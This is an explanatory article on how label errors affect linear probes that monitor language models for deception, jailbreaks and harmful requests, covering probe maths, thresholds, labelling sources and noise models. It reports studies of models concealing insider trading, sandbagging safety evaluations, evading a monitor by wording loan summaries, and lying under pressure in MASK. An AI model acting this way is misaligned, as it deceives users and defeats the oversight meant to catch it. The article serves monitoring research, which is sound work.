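# Label noise in training linear probes used as AI safety monitors

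## Probes that monitor a model, and what a wrong label is

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes the internal state of a larger neural network as input. Developers attach probes to language models to flag deception, requests for help with a cyberattack, jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) and other behaviour they want to block or review. The probe learns from examples that people or other models have labelled positive if they show the behaviour and negative if they do not. Some of these labels are wrong, and the errors are usually called label noise.

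The internal state consists of activations. A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes one vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. Nobody can tell by looking at these numbers whether a text is harmful, so a probe needs labels to find the pattern statistically.

Probes are attractive as monitors because they need little extra computation. The model already computes its activations to answer, so a probe adds little more than a weighted sum per token. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) puts a probe on all layers at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters. An earlier Anthropic post, *Cost-Effective Constitutional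 Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025), reports that screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku raises the cost of running the model by about 25%. Labelling offsets part of the saving from using a probe. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) notes that a probe may need a lot of labelled data, while a language model can often do a monitoring task from a written instruction alone.

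Two papers from January 2026 link probes to production systems. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that its findings informed the deployment of probes against misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini. The selected probe weights tokens by a learned attention rule, so it is not a plain linear probe. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a system that guards Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and does start with a linear probe. In a month-long trial on production traffic, that probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the two together flagged 0.05% of queries.

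### From a text to a score

A text of $T$ tokens yields $T$ vectors $h_1,\dots,h_T$ at a given layer, but the probe takes a single vector $x$. The simplest choice is the last one, $x=h_T$, since by then the model has processed the whole text. The mean, $x=\frac{1}{T}\sum_t h_t$, gives every token equal weight. Tillman and Mossing also try the maximum of each entry over all tokens. Other designs score each token first and then keep the highest score, usually after smoothing neighbouring scores so that one odd token cannot set off the monitor. Scoring before combining makes a difference for the maximum but not for the mean, because the average of the token scores equals the score of the average vector.

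How a probe combines tokens can determine whether a monitor works, even when every label is correct. Kramár and colleagues inserted attack requests into very long prompts full of source code. A linear probe on the mean missed 99.13% of them, presumably because averaging dilutes the signal from a short request. A linear probe that takes the maximum of a running average missed only 1.73%, but it also flagged 13.55% of harmless long prompts, compared with 0.5% for the probe on the mean.

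Given $x$, the probe computes a weighted sum of its entries and compares the result with a threshold $t$:

$$s(x)=w^\top x+b,\qquad \text{flag the text if } s(x)\ge t.$$

The weights $w$ define a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far a text's activation vector lies along it. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026), the last-token probe for a 7-billion-parameter model has 3,584 weights, one for each entry of the activation vector.

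There is more than one way to find $w$. A logistic-regression probe converts the score into a probability, using $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and takes the weights that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[-y_i\log\sigma(s(x_i))-(1-y_i)\log\big(1-\sigma(s(x_i))\big)\Big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

Here $y_i$ is the recorded label of example $i$, 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. The bracket is close to zero when the recorded label gets a high probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The last term penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. Wu and Wei fit probes on raw activations in this way, as do Tillman and Mossing.

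A mean-difference probe, also known as a mass-mean probe, needs no optimisation. Its direction is the mean activation of the $n_+$ recorded positives minus that of the $n_-$ recorded negatives:

$$w=\frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}x_i-\frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{i:\,y_i=0}x_i .$$

If the recorded positives average (3, 1) and the recorded negatives average (1, 1), then $w$ is (2, 0) and the second entry drops out of the score. Unlike logistic regression, the formula does not account for how the entries vary together. Both formulas group activations into classes by recorded label alone, so a wrong label puts an activation in the wrong class.

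Developers set the threshold last, normally on separate data. One common rule is to choose $t$ so that the probe flags 1% of benign prompts. Shire and Kim (2026) start from this rule in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. Kramár and colleagues instead minimise a weighted sum of error rates, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. This step needs labels too, since somebody has to decide which prompts are benign.

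### How developers judge a monitor

At a fixed threshold, the false-positive rate is the share of negatives that the monitor flags, and recall (or the true-positive rate) is the share of positives that it flags. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate. AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn positive scores above a randomly drawn negative, with a tie counting as half. AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance.

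Most of the ROC curve is irrelevant to a monitor on live traffic. Suppose that 100 out of a million exchanges are harmful and that the monitor has a recall of 90%. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it flags 90 harmful exchanges and about 10,000 harmless ones, which is unworkable if each flag blocks a user or goes to a human reviewer. With a rate of 0.01%, it flags only about 100 harmless ones. AUROC barely reflects this difference. A monitor that catches nothing at false-positive rates below 1% and everything at higher rates still scores 0.99. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues consider ordinary AUROC unreliable at low false-positive rates and recall at a single false-positive rate too noisy, so they compute the area on a logarithmic scale, for false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

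AUROC also doesn't depend on the threshold. Shire and Kim kept probes and thresholds fixed while replacing the underlying model with an updated version. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in any of their 18 main comparisons. The cause was the model update rather than label noise, but anything that shifts all scores by the same amount leaves the ranking intact and the threshold in the wrong place. An experiment on label noise that reports only AUROC could miss this kind of damage.

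### True labels, recorded labels and two pairs of rates

An example's true label is positive if the example meets the stated definition of the behaviour and negative otherwise. Its recorded label is the one in the dataset. Four rates describe how often the two differ. The flip rates are conditional on the true label: $r_0$ is the probability that a true negative is recorded as positive, and $r_1$ is the probability that a true positive is recorded as negative. The contamination rates are conditional on the recorded label: $a$ is the share of recorded positives that are truly negative, and $b$ is the share of recorded negatives that are truly positive.

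Flip rates describe the labeller. What the probe trains on depends on the contamination rates, and to get from one pair to the other one needs the share $\pi$ of true positives. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, give the conversion. With $\tilde\pi$ for the share of examples recorded as positive,

$$\tilde\pi=(1-r_1)\,\pi+r_0\,(1-\pi),\qquad a=\frac{r_0(1-\pi)}{\tilde\pi},\qquad b=\frac{r_1\,\pi}{1-\tilde\pi}.$$

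The share of texts that are harmful, $\pi$, has a large effect on $a$ and $b$, the shares of harmful and harmless labels that are wrong. Suppose a labeller marks 2% of harmless texts as harmful and misses 10% of harmful ones. If 100 of 10,000 texts are harmful, the labeller records 90 true positives and 198 false ones, so $a$ is 69% and $b$ is about 0.1%. If half of the 10,000 texts are harmful, the same error rates give 4,500 true positives and 100 false ones, so $a$ is about 2% and $b$ is about 9%. The labeller is 98% accurate on harmless texts in both cases, so a developer can learn very little about the training set from that figure alone.

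When errors are unrelated to the content of the texts, the contamination rates $a$ and $b$ fully describe the damage. A fraction $a$ of the recorded positives are then typical negatives and the rest are typical positives, while a fraction $b$ of the recorded negatives are typical positives and the rest are typical negatives. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) uses this model. If $a+b$ reaches 1, both recorded groups contain the same mix of positives and negatives, and no method can learn anything from the labels.

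### What the chance of an error depends on

Learning theorists classify label errors by what the probability of a flip may depend on. In the most benign model, called random classification noise, every label flips with the same probability, which is below one half. A faulty labelling tool that inverts one in fifty saved answers, regardless of the text, would produce this kind of noise.

*Binary classification with corrupted labels* (2021) defines class-dependent noise as noise in which the two flip rates may differ, but neither depends on the content. For example, suppose each deceptive transcript contains exactly one deceptive message, and reviewers read a randomly chosen 80% of the messages in every transcript. They will miss a fifth of the deceptive transcripts and label no honest transcript deceptive, so $r_1=0.2$ and $r_0=0$.

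Under Massart noise, the probability of a wrong label can vary from text to text but stays under a fixed bound smaller than one half, so the correct label is always the more probable one. For example, labellers of cybersecurity prompts might err on 1% of blunt requests for malware and 40% of questions about how a famous breach worked. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019), in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, study this noise for halfspaces, which are linear classifiers with a threshold. In an equivalent description, which *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (2025) traces to work from 1988, an adversary chooses the labels for a randomly selected share of the examples. It is plausible that human annotators' error rates vary with the text, and Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*,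 expect more noise on harder cases.

The agnostic model drops the bound and lets an adversary corrupt any labels. The only limit is on their overall share, which *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020) sets below one half. Suppose that a judge, meaning a language model prompted to assign labels, mistakes every request written in cipher for gibberish and labels it harmless. If harmful requests in cipher make up 2% of the data, then only 2% of the labels are wrong, but the probability of an error on those requests is 1, so no Massart bound holds.

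These noise models overlap. Equal flips are a special case of all the others, and class-dependent flips satisfy the Massart bound if both rates are below one half. For a monitor, a coarser division into random and systematic errors is more useful. An error is random if its probability depends at most on the true class, as with the faulty tool or the partial reading. It is systematic if someone could predict it from the content of the text, as with the cipher.

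### Slips, disputed cases and wrong concepts

The classification so far assumes that each example has a true label and that the labeller was trying to give it. Often one of these assumptions is false, but researchers still use the word "noise".

The simplest kind of wrong label is a slip, in which the labeller misread the text or pressed the wrong key and would correct the label on a second look.

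Informed people disagree about how to label other texts. A request to explain an exploit may be a student's homework or preparation for an attack, and the text alone may not show which. Menon and colleagues distinguish this ambiguity from labelling error. In their model, an example can have a probability strictly between 0 and 1 of being positive even when nobody has made a mistake, and noise is only the uncertainty that labelling adds. *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* (2021) instead includes ambiguity among the possible sources of label noise. In practice, ambiguity and error are mixed together. Wu and Wei describe the labels of their policy-violation dataset, which combine human votes, listed categories and the verdicts of judges, as likely noisier than those of their other five datasets, but do not say how much of the noise is error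 and how much is disagreement.

Some labels consistently measure the wrong concept. Whether a label is wrong in this way depends on what the monitor is for. Wu and Wei also built a dataset on prompt injection, the trick of planting instructions in a web page or e-mail that an AI agent will process. Every example contains a planted request, and the label records whether that request is harmful. These labels are right for a monitor of harmful requests, but half of them are wrong for a developer who wants to flag planted instructions of any kind, because the harmless examples should then be labeled positive and are labeled negative.

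Trained probes also confuse neighbouring concepts. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that merely sound harmful. Wrong labels need not be the cause, since a probe trained on correct labels can still learn to detect harmful wording instead of harmful intent if the two almost always occur together in the training set.

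Having a second person label the same examples will usually reveal accidental mistakes. It also reveals cases where labellers disagree because the definition is unclear, but neither label is wrong until someone makes the definition more precise. If the labelling instructions describe the wrong concept, careful labellers will still agree with each other, so a high rate of agreement doesn't reveal the problem.

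## Where the labels come from and how each source goes wrong

Developers can create labeled examples of deception by telling a model to be honest in half of the cases and deceptive in the other half, then recording the instruction as the label. Nobody has to read the answers. Developers also take labels from judges, human annotators and programs that compare answers with a key. The choice of source largely determines which mistakes end up in the dataset.

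### Labels from an instruction

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes for Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on two datasets. One contrasts instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other consists of responses to simple role-playing scenarios. They tested the probes in situations closer to what a monitor would face, including ones where the model conceals insider trading or deliberately underperforms in a safety evaluation. AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

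The reported catch rate may be too high. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) replicated the work, found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the threshold, and got a catch rate of 73.2% after correcting it. The correction does not affect the AUROCs, because they do not depend on the threshold.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the instruction-pair dataset, in which the model does not deceive anyone. The researchers feed in each factual statement as if the model had written it, once after the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and once after the same instruction with "deceptive" in place of "honest". The probe trains on the activations of all but the last five tokens of the statement. It therefore gets "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the sentence true or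 false, and only the instruction distinguishes the positives from the negatives.

A label taken from the model's instruction always matches the instruction, but it can easily be wrong about whether the text is deceptive. For example, half a sentence about whales gets labeled deceptive if it follows an instruction to deceive, though few people would call it a lie. Even when the model writes its own answers, it may ignore the instruction and tell the truth. These errors are systematic because they occur wherever the model doesn't do what it was told.

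Natarajan and colleagues measured how much the wording of the instructions matters. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the set of facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

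The researchers also wrote instruction pairs for 16 specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and forgery. Across ten test datasets, the probe trained with the default pair had a mean AUROC of 0.689. Picking the best specific probe for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797, but this is an upper bound because they chose the probes using the test data. A single probe chosen on separate data reached 0.721. When they generated new test data for each kind of deception, the matching probe beat the default one for 12 of the 16, but ranked among the top three for only 8.

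The default probe did worst on the known-facts part of MASK, a benchmark of lying under pressure that Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The MASK Benchmark*. Its AUROC there was 0.374, so it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In one case, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson with orders to protect the company's reputation, and the probe flags its truthful answer to a question about the 737 MAX. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe treats the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie, which would mean that it has learned something about instructions rather than about lying. The activations seem to contain the information needed to detect lies. Probes trained on part of a test dataset and tested on the rest reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, although some of that may come from cues peculiar to each dataset.

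### Labels from a judge or from people

Instructions only work for behaviour that a model will produce on request. For other concepts, developers often ask a judge to label examples. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) wanted to flag conversations in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences, such as a request for medical advice. They had GPT-4o write and label the training set. At first it relied too heavily on particular words to signal high or low stakes. They then asked it for a range of situations, and then for user messages that fit each situation in different tones, lengths, languages and styles.

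McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each message and its own confidence, both from 1 to 10. They discarded messages with stakes between 4 and 7 or confidence below 8. They also trained a classifier that uses which words occur but ignores their order, and used it to remove messages whose stakes were predictable from words such as "minor" or "trivial".

These filters address disputed cases and giveaway vocabulary, but they don't catch labels that are wrong and have high confidence scores. If GPT-4o confidently rated every mention of a hospital as high-stakes, a joke about hospital food would get a 9 for stakes and a 9 for confidence and enter the training set. Such errors tend to be systematic because a judge mislabels similar texts in the same way, so asking the same judge again is unlikely to reveal them.

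McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o and the same filters to label their six test datasets, which came from outside sources and included medical notes and attempts to provoke harmful answers. A probe that had learned one of GPT-4o's misunderstandings would therefore be marked correct for repeating it. The researchers also labeled subsets by hand and reported high consistency with GPT-4o, which makes large errors of this kind less likely. The filters also removed borderline messages, which a monitor on live traffic would encounter. Even on the clear cases, the best probe, which weights tokens by a learned rule, found only 43% of high-stakes messages at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor.

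A developer can also keep the doubtful cases and record the doubt in their labels. The logistic loss accepts any recorded label $y_i$ between 0 and 1, and for a single example it is smallest when the probe's probability equals $y_i$. A label of 0.6 therefore pushes the probability towards 0.6 rather than towards 0 or 1. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on soft labels like this from a fine-tuned classifier, but found that hard labels from their data-generation pipeline worked about as well.

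Human annotators make slips, and voting removes most of them. If three people each misread a text 10% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Voting helps much less when qualified annotators disagree about a text. Suppose 60% of them would call a question about a software exploit harmful. Three drawn at random will label it harmful by majority vote 65% of the time, so the label depends a good deal on which three are drawn. A hundred votes would almost certainly produce the label "harmful", but that label would only reflect the majority view among the people the developer hired. A majority of security engineers, who handle exploits every day, may well label a whole class of such questions harmless, so the choice of annotator pool can shift labels systematically.

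### Labels from an answer key

Labelling seems easy in mathematics, because a program can compare the model's final answer with the correct one. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) used such labels to train probes that predict whether a model's reasoning will end in a wrong answer. They collected 144,000 attempts at 35,854 hard problems from each of two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their main probe is a small transformer instead of a linear classifier, but either would have the same labelling problem.

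The grader rejected some correct answers because of their form. For example, a model would answer "true" when the key was "yes", or "true" or "false" when the key was a letter. The grader also marked answers wrong when it could not parse them, which affected 2,994 of the failed attempts that the researchers examined for the larger model.

Correcting the mismatched answers barely changed the overall results, moving the AUROC for predicting a wrong answer by at most 0.004. But the errors were concentrated in one part of the study, where Subhnil and colleagues tried to separate problems beyond the model's ability from problems on which one bad step had ruined the attempt. They let the model continue from various points in its reasoning and counted how often it reached the right answer. If the key has "yes" and the grader rejects every "true", all these continuations are marked wrong, and an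 easy problem can look impossible. For the larger model, grading defects meant that the attempt used to represent a problem was not a verified failure in 20.3% of problems. Problems labelled as beyond the model made up 65% of those affected, compared with 43% of the whole set.

The form of the answer usually follows from the question, so the grader's errors can be partly predicted from the question alone. When the researchers removed the affected problems, the AUROC of the best classifier without access to activations fell from 0.666 to 0.617, while that of the classifier with access fell only from 0.721 to 0.700. One explanation is that the classifier without access had been predicting the grader's mistakes. Another, which Subhnil and colleagues point out, is that the removed problems may include truly impossible ones that are easy to recognise from their text.

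### Labels that tokens inherit

A monitor that can interrupt a model mid-answer needs a score at every token, but the label usually applies to the whole text. The simplest solution is to give every token the label of its text. If a harmful exchange has 1,000 tokens and only the last 100 contain anything harmful, this wrongly labels the other 900 as harmful. Tokens in harmless exchanges get the right label, so every error is a harmless token labeled harmful. The errors are also systematic, because they fall mainly on the tokens before the harmful part.

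Cunningham and colleagues show what happens when every token gets the label of its whole exchange. In their example, two exchanges start with the same harmless text, then one turns harmful and the other does not. Every token in the shared opening therefore appears once with label 1 and once with label 0. If the probe gives such a token a probability $p$ of being harmful, the combined loss is $-\log p-\log(1-p)$, which is smallest at $p=0.5$, so the probe learns to give the harmless opening a 50% probability of being harmful. Subhnil and colleagues, who gave every step of a reasoning attempt the label of its final answer, prove more generally that with enough data and a flexible enough probe, the prediction at each step becomes the probability of the final label given the text so far. This is useful for forecasting how a text will end, but a monitor that blocks text must detect whether anything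 harmful has appeared yet.

Cunningham and colleagues soften the problem by changing how much each token counts. They first average the probe's scores over the last 16 tokens, which gives a smoothed score $\bar z_t$ at position $t$. The loss for an exchange with label $y$ is then a weighted sum of the ordinary logistic losses $\ell$:

$$\sum_t w_t\,\ell\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big),\qquad w_t=\frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)} .$$

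The weights add up to 1, and positions with high scores get most of the weight. The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on them, and the researchers set it to 1.

A harmful exchange might have just three positions, with smoothed scores of −4, −4 and 3. The probe scores the first two positions as harmless and the third as harmful, which is what a developer would want. With equal weights the loss would be about 2.7, nearly all of it from the first two positions, so training would push their scores up. With the weights above, the third position gets 99.8% of the weight and the loss is about 0.06. If the same three scores came from a harmless exchange, the loss would be about 1.0 with equal weights but 3.0 with the weights above, because the false alarm at the third position would dominate. This weighting suits a monitor that stops the answer at the first alarm.

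In tests on about 7,000 attempts to break the safeguards, a probe trained without smoothing or weighting missed the most attacks. Adding either one helped, and adding both worked best. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from correcting inherited labels, since smoothing also suppresses isolated spikes in the probe's scores. The method also depends on the exchange's label being correct. If a judge has labelled a harmless exchange harmful, the weights concentrate the loss on the tokens the probe already scores as most suspicious.

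### The missing examples of strategic deception

Developers can read a request and debate whether it is harmful, but whether a response is deceptive also depends on what the model believes and wants. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, which they define as systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome.

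Part of the difficulty is that a reflex can look like a strategy. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden, may be exploiting its owner's beliefs or may simply have learned that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues compare this with a model trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the model came to describe applicants from other countries more critically. This gets past the monitor, but it could be a reflex. Smith and colleagues lean towards that explanation and say that only further experiments could settle the label. They also warn against mixing strategies and reflexes in a test, because a detector that works perfectly on strategies might not react to reflexes at all.

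Role-play can also make labels wrong. In one MASK scenario, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents after a security breach that nobody else knows about. When the president asks whether the documents are secure, Gemini 2.5 Pro assures him that they are, while describing its own upright posture and steady voice. MASK would label this dishonest, but the model seems to be writing fiction, and an actor who speaks false lines on stage isn't deceiving the audience. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect such prompts in real use. All except Gemma rated most parts of MASK much less plausible than a set of real prompts, though the researchers admit that the question itself may have made the models suspicious.

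The same doubt affects the insider-trading test that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used. The model plays Alpha, a trading bot with an elaborate persona, and hides a tip from its boss. If playing a deceptive character doesn't count as strategic deception, some of the positives behind their high AUROCs are mislabeled for a monitor meant to catch strategic deception.

In another dataset, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says the correct answer will help build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. If the model knows the answer but gives a wrong one, the label is "deceptive". Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plans. A model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to add that explanation, so the label is probably wrong in these cases. The dataset's prompts have since become less heavy-handed.

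A prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, Alibaba's model. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, which contradicts what it says elsewhere, so a simple labelling rule would label the claim a lie. But Gemini was very hard to talk out of the claim, which was not the case when it was told to *pretend* to be Qwen. The researchers conclude that the prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case the claim was sincere. By contrast, when Gemini was role-playing in the MASK scenarios, telling it that it could stop almost always made it stop.

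They consider five ways around these problems and find none of them sufficient:

- **Look for known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent.** These are easier to produce, but the labeller still has to establish what the model believes and decide whether a line of fiction counts.
- **Take the label from the chain of thought,** the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. A stated plan to deceive leaves little doubt. But every deception that the model does not write down gets recorded as honest, and a probe trained on such labels may learn to detect only the written plans.
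- **Train a known belief into the model,** for example with synthetic documents that treat it as fact. Sometimes the model adopts the belief and sometimes it doesn't, and checking requires the same methods as for any other belief.
- **Study deception in natural settings.** Actions are better evidence of belief than words, but there are also more competing explanations for them. Writing in 2025, Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that models did not yet deceive strategically in such settings.
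- **Train on simple deception and hope that the probe generalises.** It might, but nobody could confirm this without the missing examples.

How much this matters depends on the monitor's purpose. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a strong hope, that detectors will support confident claims about a model's beliefs, from a weak hope, that they will be one useful auditing tool among several. For the weak hope, a detector that reacts to misbehaviour in general is good enough, and researchers can label its test cases by what the model did. Smith and colleagues' objections are much more damaging to the strong hope.

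### Asking for the belief first

Researchers can label lies more accurately by first finding out what the model believes. If a model thinks a country's poverty rate is 9% and says so, but the rate is 11%, the model is mistaken rather than lying. A label based on factual accuracy would count this answer as a lie, and this mislabeling would occur mostly on obscure topics, where models make more mistakes. Ren and colleagues built MASK to avoid this systematic error.

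For each proposition, Ren and colleagues first put the model in a situation that rewards a false statement, such as writing a press release for a company with something to hide. They then ask about the same proposition three times without pressure. If it has only two possible answers, they add two indirect questions. A judge translates each response into a position on the proposition, and a program compares the positions. If the statement under pressure contradicts a belief the model expresses consistently in its neutral answers, the label is "lie". If the model dodges the question under pressure, or its neutral answers are inconsistent, the example goes into a separate category. They checked the procedure against manual labels on 150 examples and found 86.4% agreement. By this measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases and Grok 2 in 63.0%.

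The method determines whether the model contradicted itself, but it assumes that the model intended to mislead. Ren and colleagues say that they built this intent into the scenarios and did not check for it in each answer. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) notes that one of MASK's six categories has no belief questions, because the prompt supplies the facts. The secret service scenario, the most striking example in Smith and colleagues' critique, comes from this category, so nobody had elicited a belief there.

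Their Qwen experiment is a more serious challenge to the method. MASK measures the belief in one conversation and the statement in another, so the label is right only if the belief is the same in both. Ren and colleagues knew of this risk and excluded prompts that claim to present new evidence. But the prompt that got Gemini to identify as Qwen contained an assertion and no evidence. Asking about the belief in the same conversation would not help much either, since a model that is keeping up a lie would presumably lie again.

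Cooney and colleagues looked for beliefs that also affect what a model does. They focused on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study them. A model trained to say that the sky is green may believe it, or may repeat it without any belief, and in neither case is it lying. In seven existing families of model organisms, they found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. They therefore trained 13 new ones that mention the hidden belief in their chain of thought and act on it. One believes that the user is a woman. It uses feminine endings when asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly.

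Detectors that had worked on models instructed to lie did much worse on these models. Cooney and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which averages the detection rates for lies and for honest answers. Chance is 0.5. The median fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65 for the two kinds of activation probe and a classifier based on token probabilities. A judge that read the chain of thought reached 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected models whose chains of thought revealed their beliefs. They acknowledge that this is circular, since proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. Verified labels therefore exist only for lies that some other method can expose, so they don't cover the lies for which a probe would be most useful.

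## What random label errors do to a probe's direction and threshold

Most of the errors described so far are systematic. Random errors, whose probability depends at most on the true class, usually do less harm, and for several kinds of probe one can calculate their effect exactly. The calculation is simplest with unlimited training data, because any damage then comes from the wrong labels and not from chance.

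### The probability of a positive label

Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that a text with activation $x$ is truly positive, and $\tilde\eta(x)$ the probability that its recorded label is positive. A text gets a positive label if it is a true positive that the labeller catches or a true negative that the labeller flips. Adding the two cases gives

$$\tilde\eta(x)=(1-r_1)\,\eta(x)+r_0\,\big(1-\eta(x)\big)=r_0+(1-r_0-r_1)\,\eta(x).$$

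The recorded probability is a linear function of the true one, and it increases as long as $r_0+r_1$ is below 1. A text that is more likely to be harmful is then also more likely to be labelled "harmful", so the ranking of texts stays the same. Menon and colleagues showed in 2015 that a developer can therefore optimise AUROC without knowing the flip rates. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) also states that the corrupted and clean labels lead to the same optimum.

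The probabilities themselves do change. If a labeller flips 2% of negatives and misses 10% of positives, $\tilde\eta$ runs from 0.02 to 0.90. A developer who trains a perfect model of the recorded labels and flags texts at a probability of 0.95 will never flag anything, even a text that is certain to be harmful. The recorded probability crosses one half where the true probability is

$$\eta=\frac{\tfrac12-r_0}{1-r_0-r_1}.$$

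If positives and negatives are flipped at the same rate, a text with a 50% chance of being labelled positive also has a 50% chance of being positive. If 2% of negatives and 10% of positives are flipped, its chance of being positive is 54.5%. For the reviewers who read only 80% of each transcript and so miss a fifth of the deceptive ones, the figure is 62.5%, so a monitor with its threshold at 50% would let through a transcript with a 60% chance of being deceptive. If a labeller misses more than half of the positives and never flips a negative, no text reaches a 50% chance of being labelled positive.

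### The mean difference gets shorter

A probe doesn't learn $\tilde\eta$ directly. It fits a formula to the labels, and the effect of the errors depends on the formula. The mean-difference probe is the easiest to analyse. Let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the mean activations of the true positives and true negatives. Since random errors mix the two classes in proportions given by the contamination rates $a$ and $b$, the means of the recorded classes are

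$$\tilde\mu_+=(1-a)\,\mu_++a\,\mu_-,\qquad \tilde\mu_-=(1-b)\,\mu_-+b\,\mu_+,$$

and subtracting one from the other gives

$$\tilde\mu_+-\tilde\mu_-=(1-a-b)\,(\mu_+-\mu_-).$$

The wrong labels shorten the probe's vector but don't change its direction. The derivation doesn't depend on how the activations are distributed. For example, suppose the true means are (3, 1) and (1, 1), with $a=0.2$ and $b=0.1$. The recorded means are then (2.6, 1) and (1.2, 1), so the probe's vector is (1.4, 0) instead of (2, 0). Every score is 0.7 times what it would have been, so the ranking is the same.

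The threshold is more vulnerable to label errors than the direction. If a developer sets it halfway between the two recorded means, the errors in the example move it from 2 to 1.9 along the first entry. In general, they move it towards the true negatives by a fraction $(a-b)/2$ of the distance between the true means. This shift is small when both classes are about equally contaminated, but it can be large when one class is much rarer than the other.

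### Linear discriminant analysis keeps its direction and loses its intercept

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) is a classical method that adjusts the mean difference for how the entries vary together. With $\delta=\mu_+-\mu_-$ and $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix within the classes, its direction is $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. Wrong labels change both ingredients. They shorten $\delta$, and they also inflate $\Sigma$, because a recorded class that contains members of both true classes is more spread out. The extra spread lies entirely along the line between the two means, so the covariance matrix becomes $\Sigma+\alpha\,\delta\delta^\top$ for some $\alpha\ge 0$. A standard formula for inverting such a matrix gives

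$$(\Sigma+\alpha\,\delta\delta^\top)^{-1}\delta=\frac{\Sigma^{-1}\delta}{1+\alpha\Delta^2},\qquad \Delta^2=\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta.$$

The weights shrink further but keep the same direction. Here $\Delta$ is the distance between the class means along the LDA direction, in standard deviations.

Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, analysed how label noise affects LDA's intercept, the constant $b$ in the probe's score, when the flip rates are equal and both true classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix. LDA calculates the intercept as if each recorded class were a single Gaussian, although wrong labels have made it a mixture of two. Cannings and colleagues prove that, unless the classes are equally common or $\Delta$ has one particular value, the fitted boundary is parallel to the best one but in the wrong place. LDA is then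 inconsistent, meaning that its error rate stays above the best achievable rate however much data it gets. According to them, Lachenbruch had already shown in 1966 that LDA tolerates equal flips when the classes are equally common, but they regard this as very much the exception.

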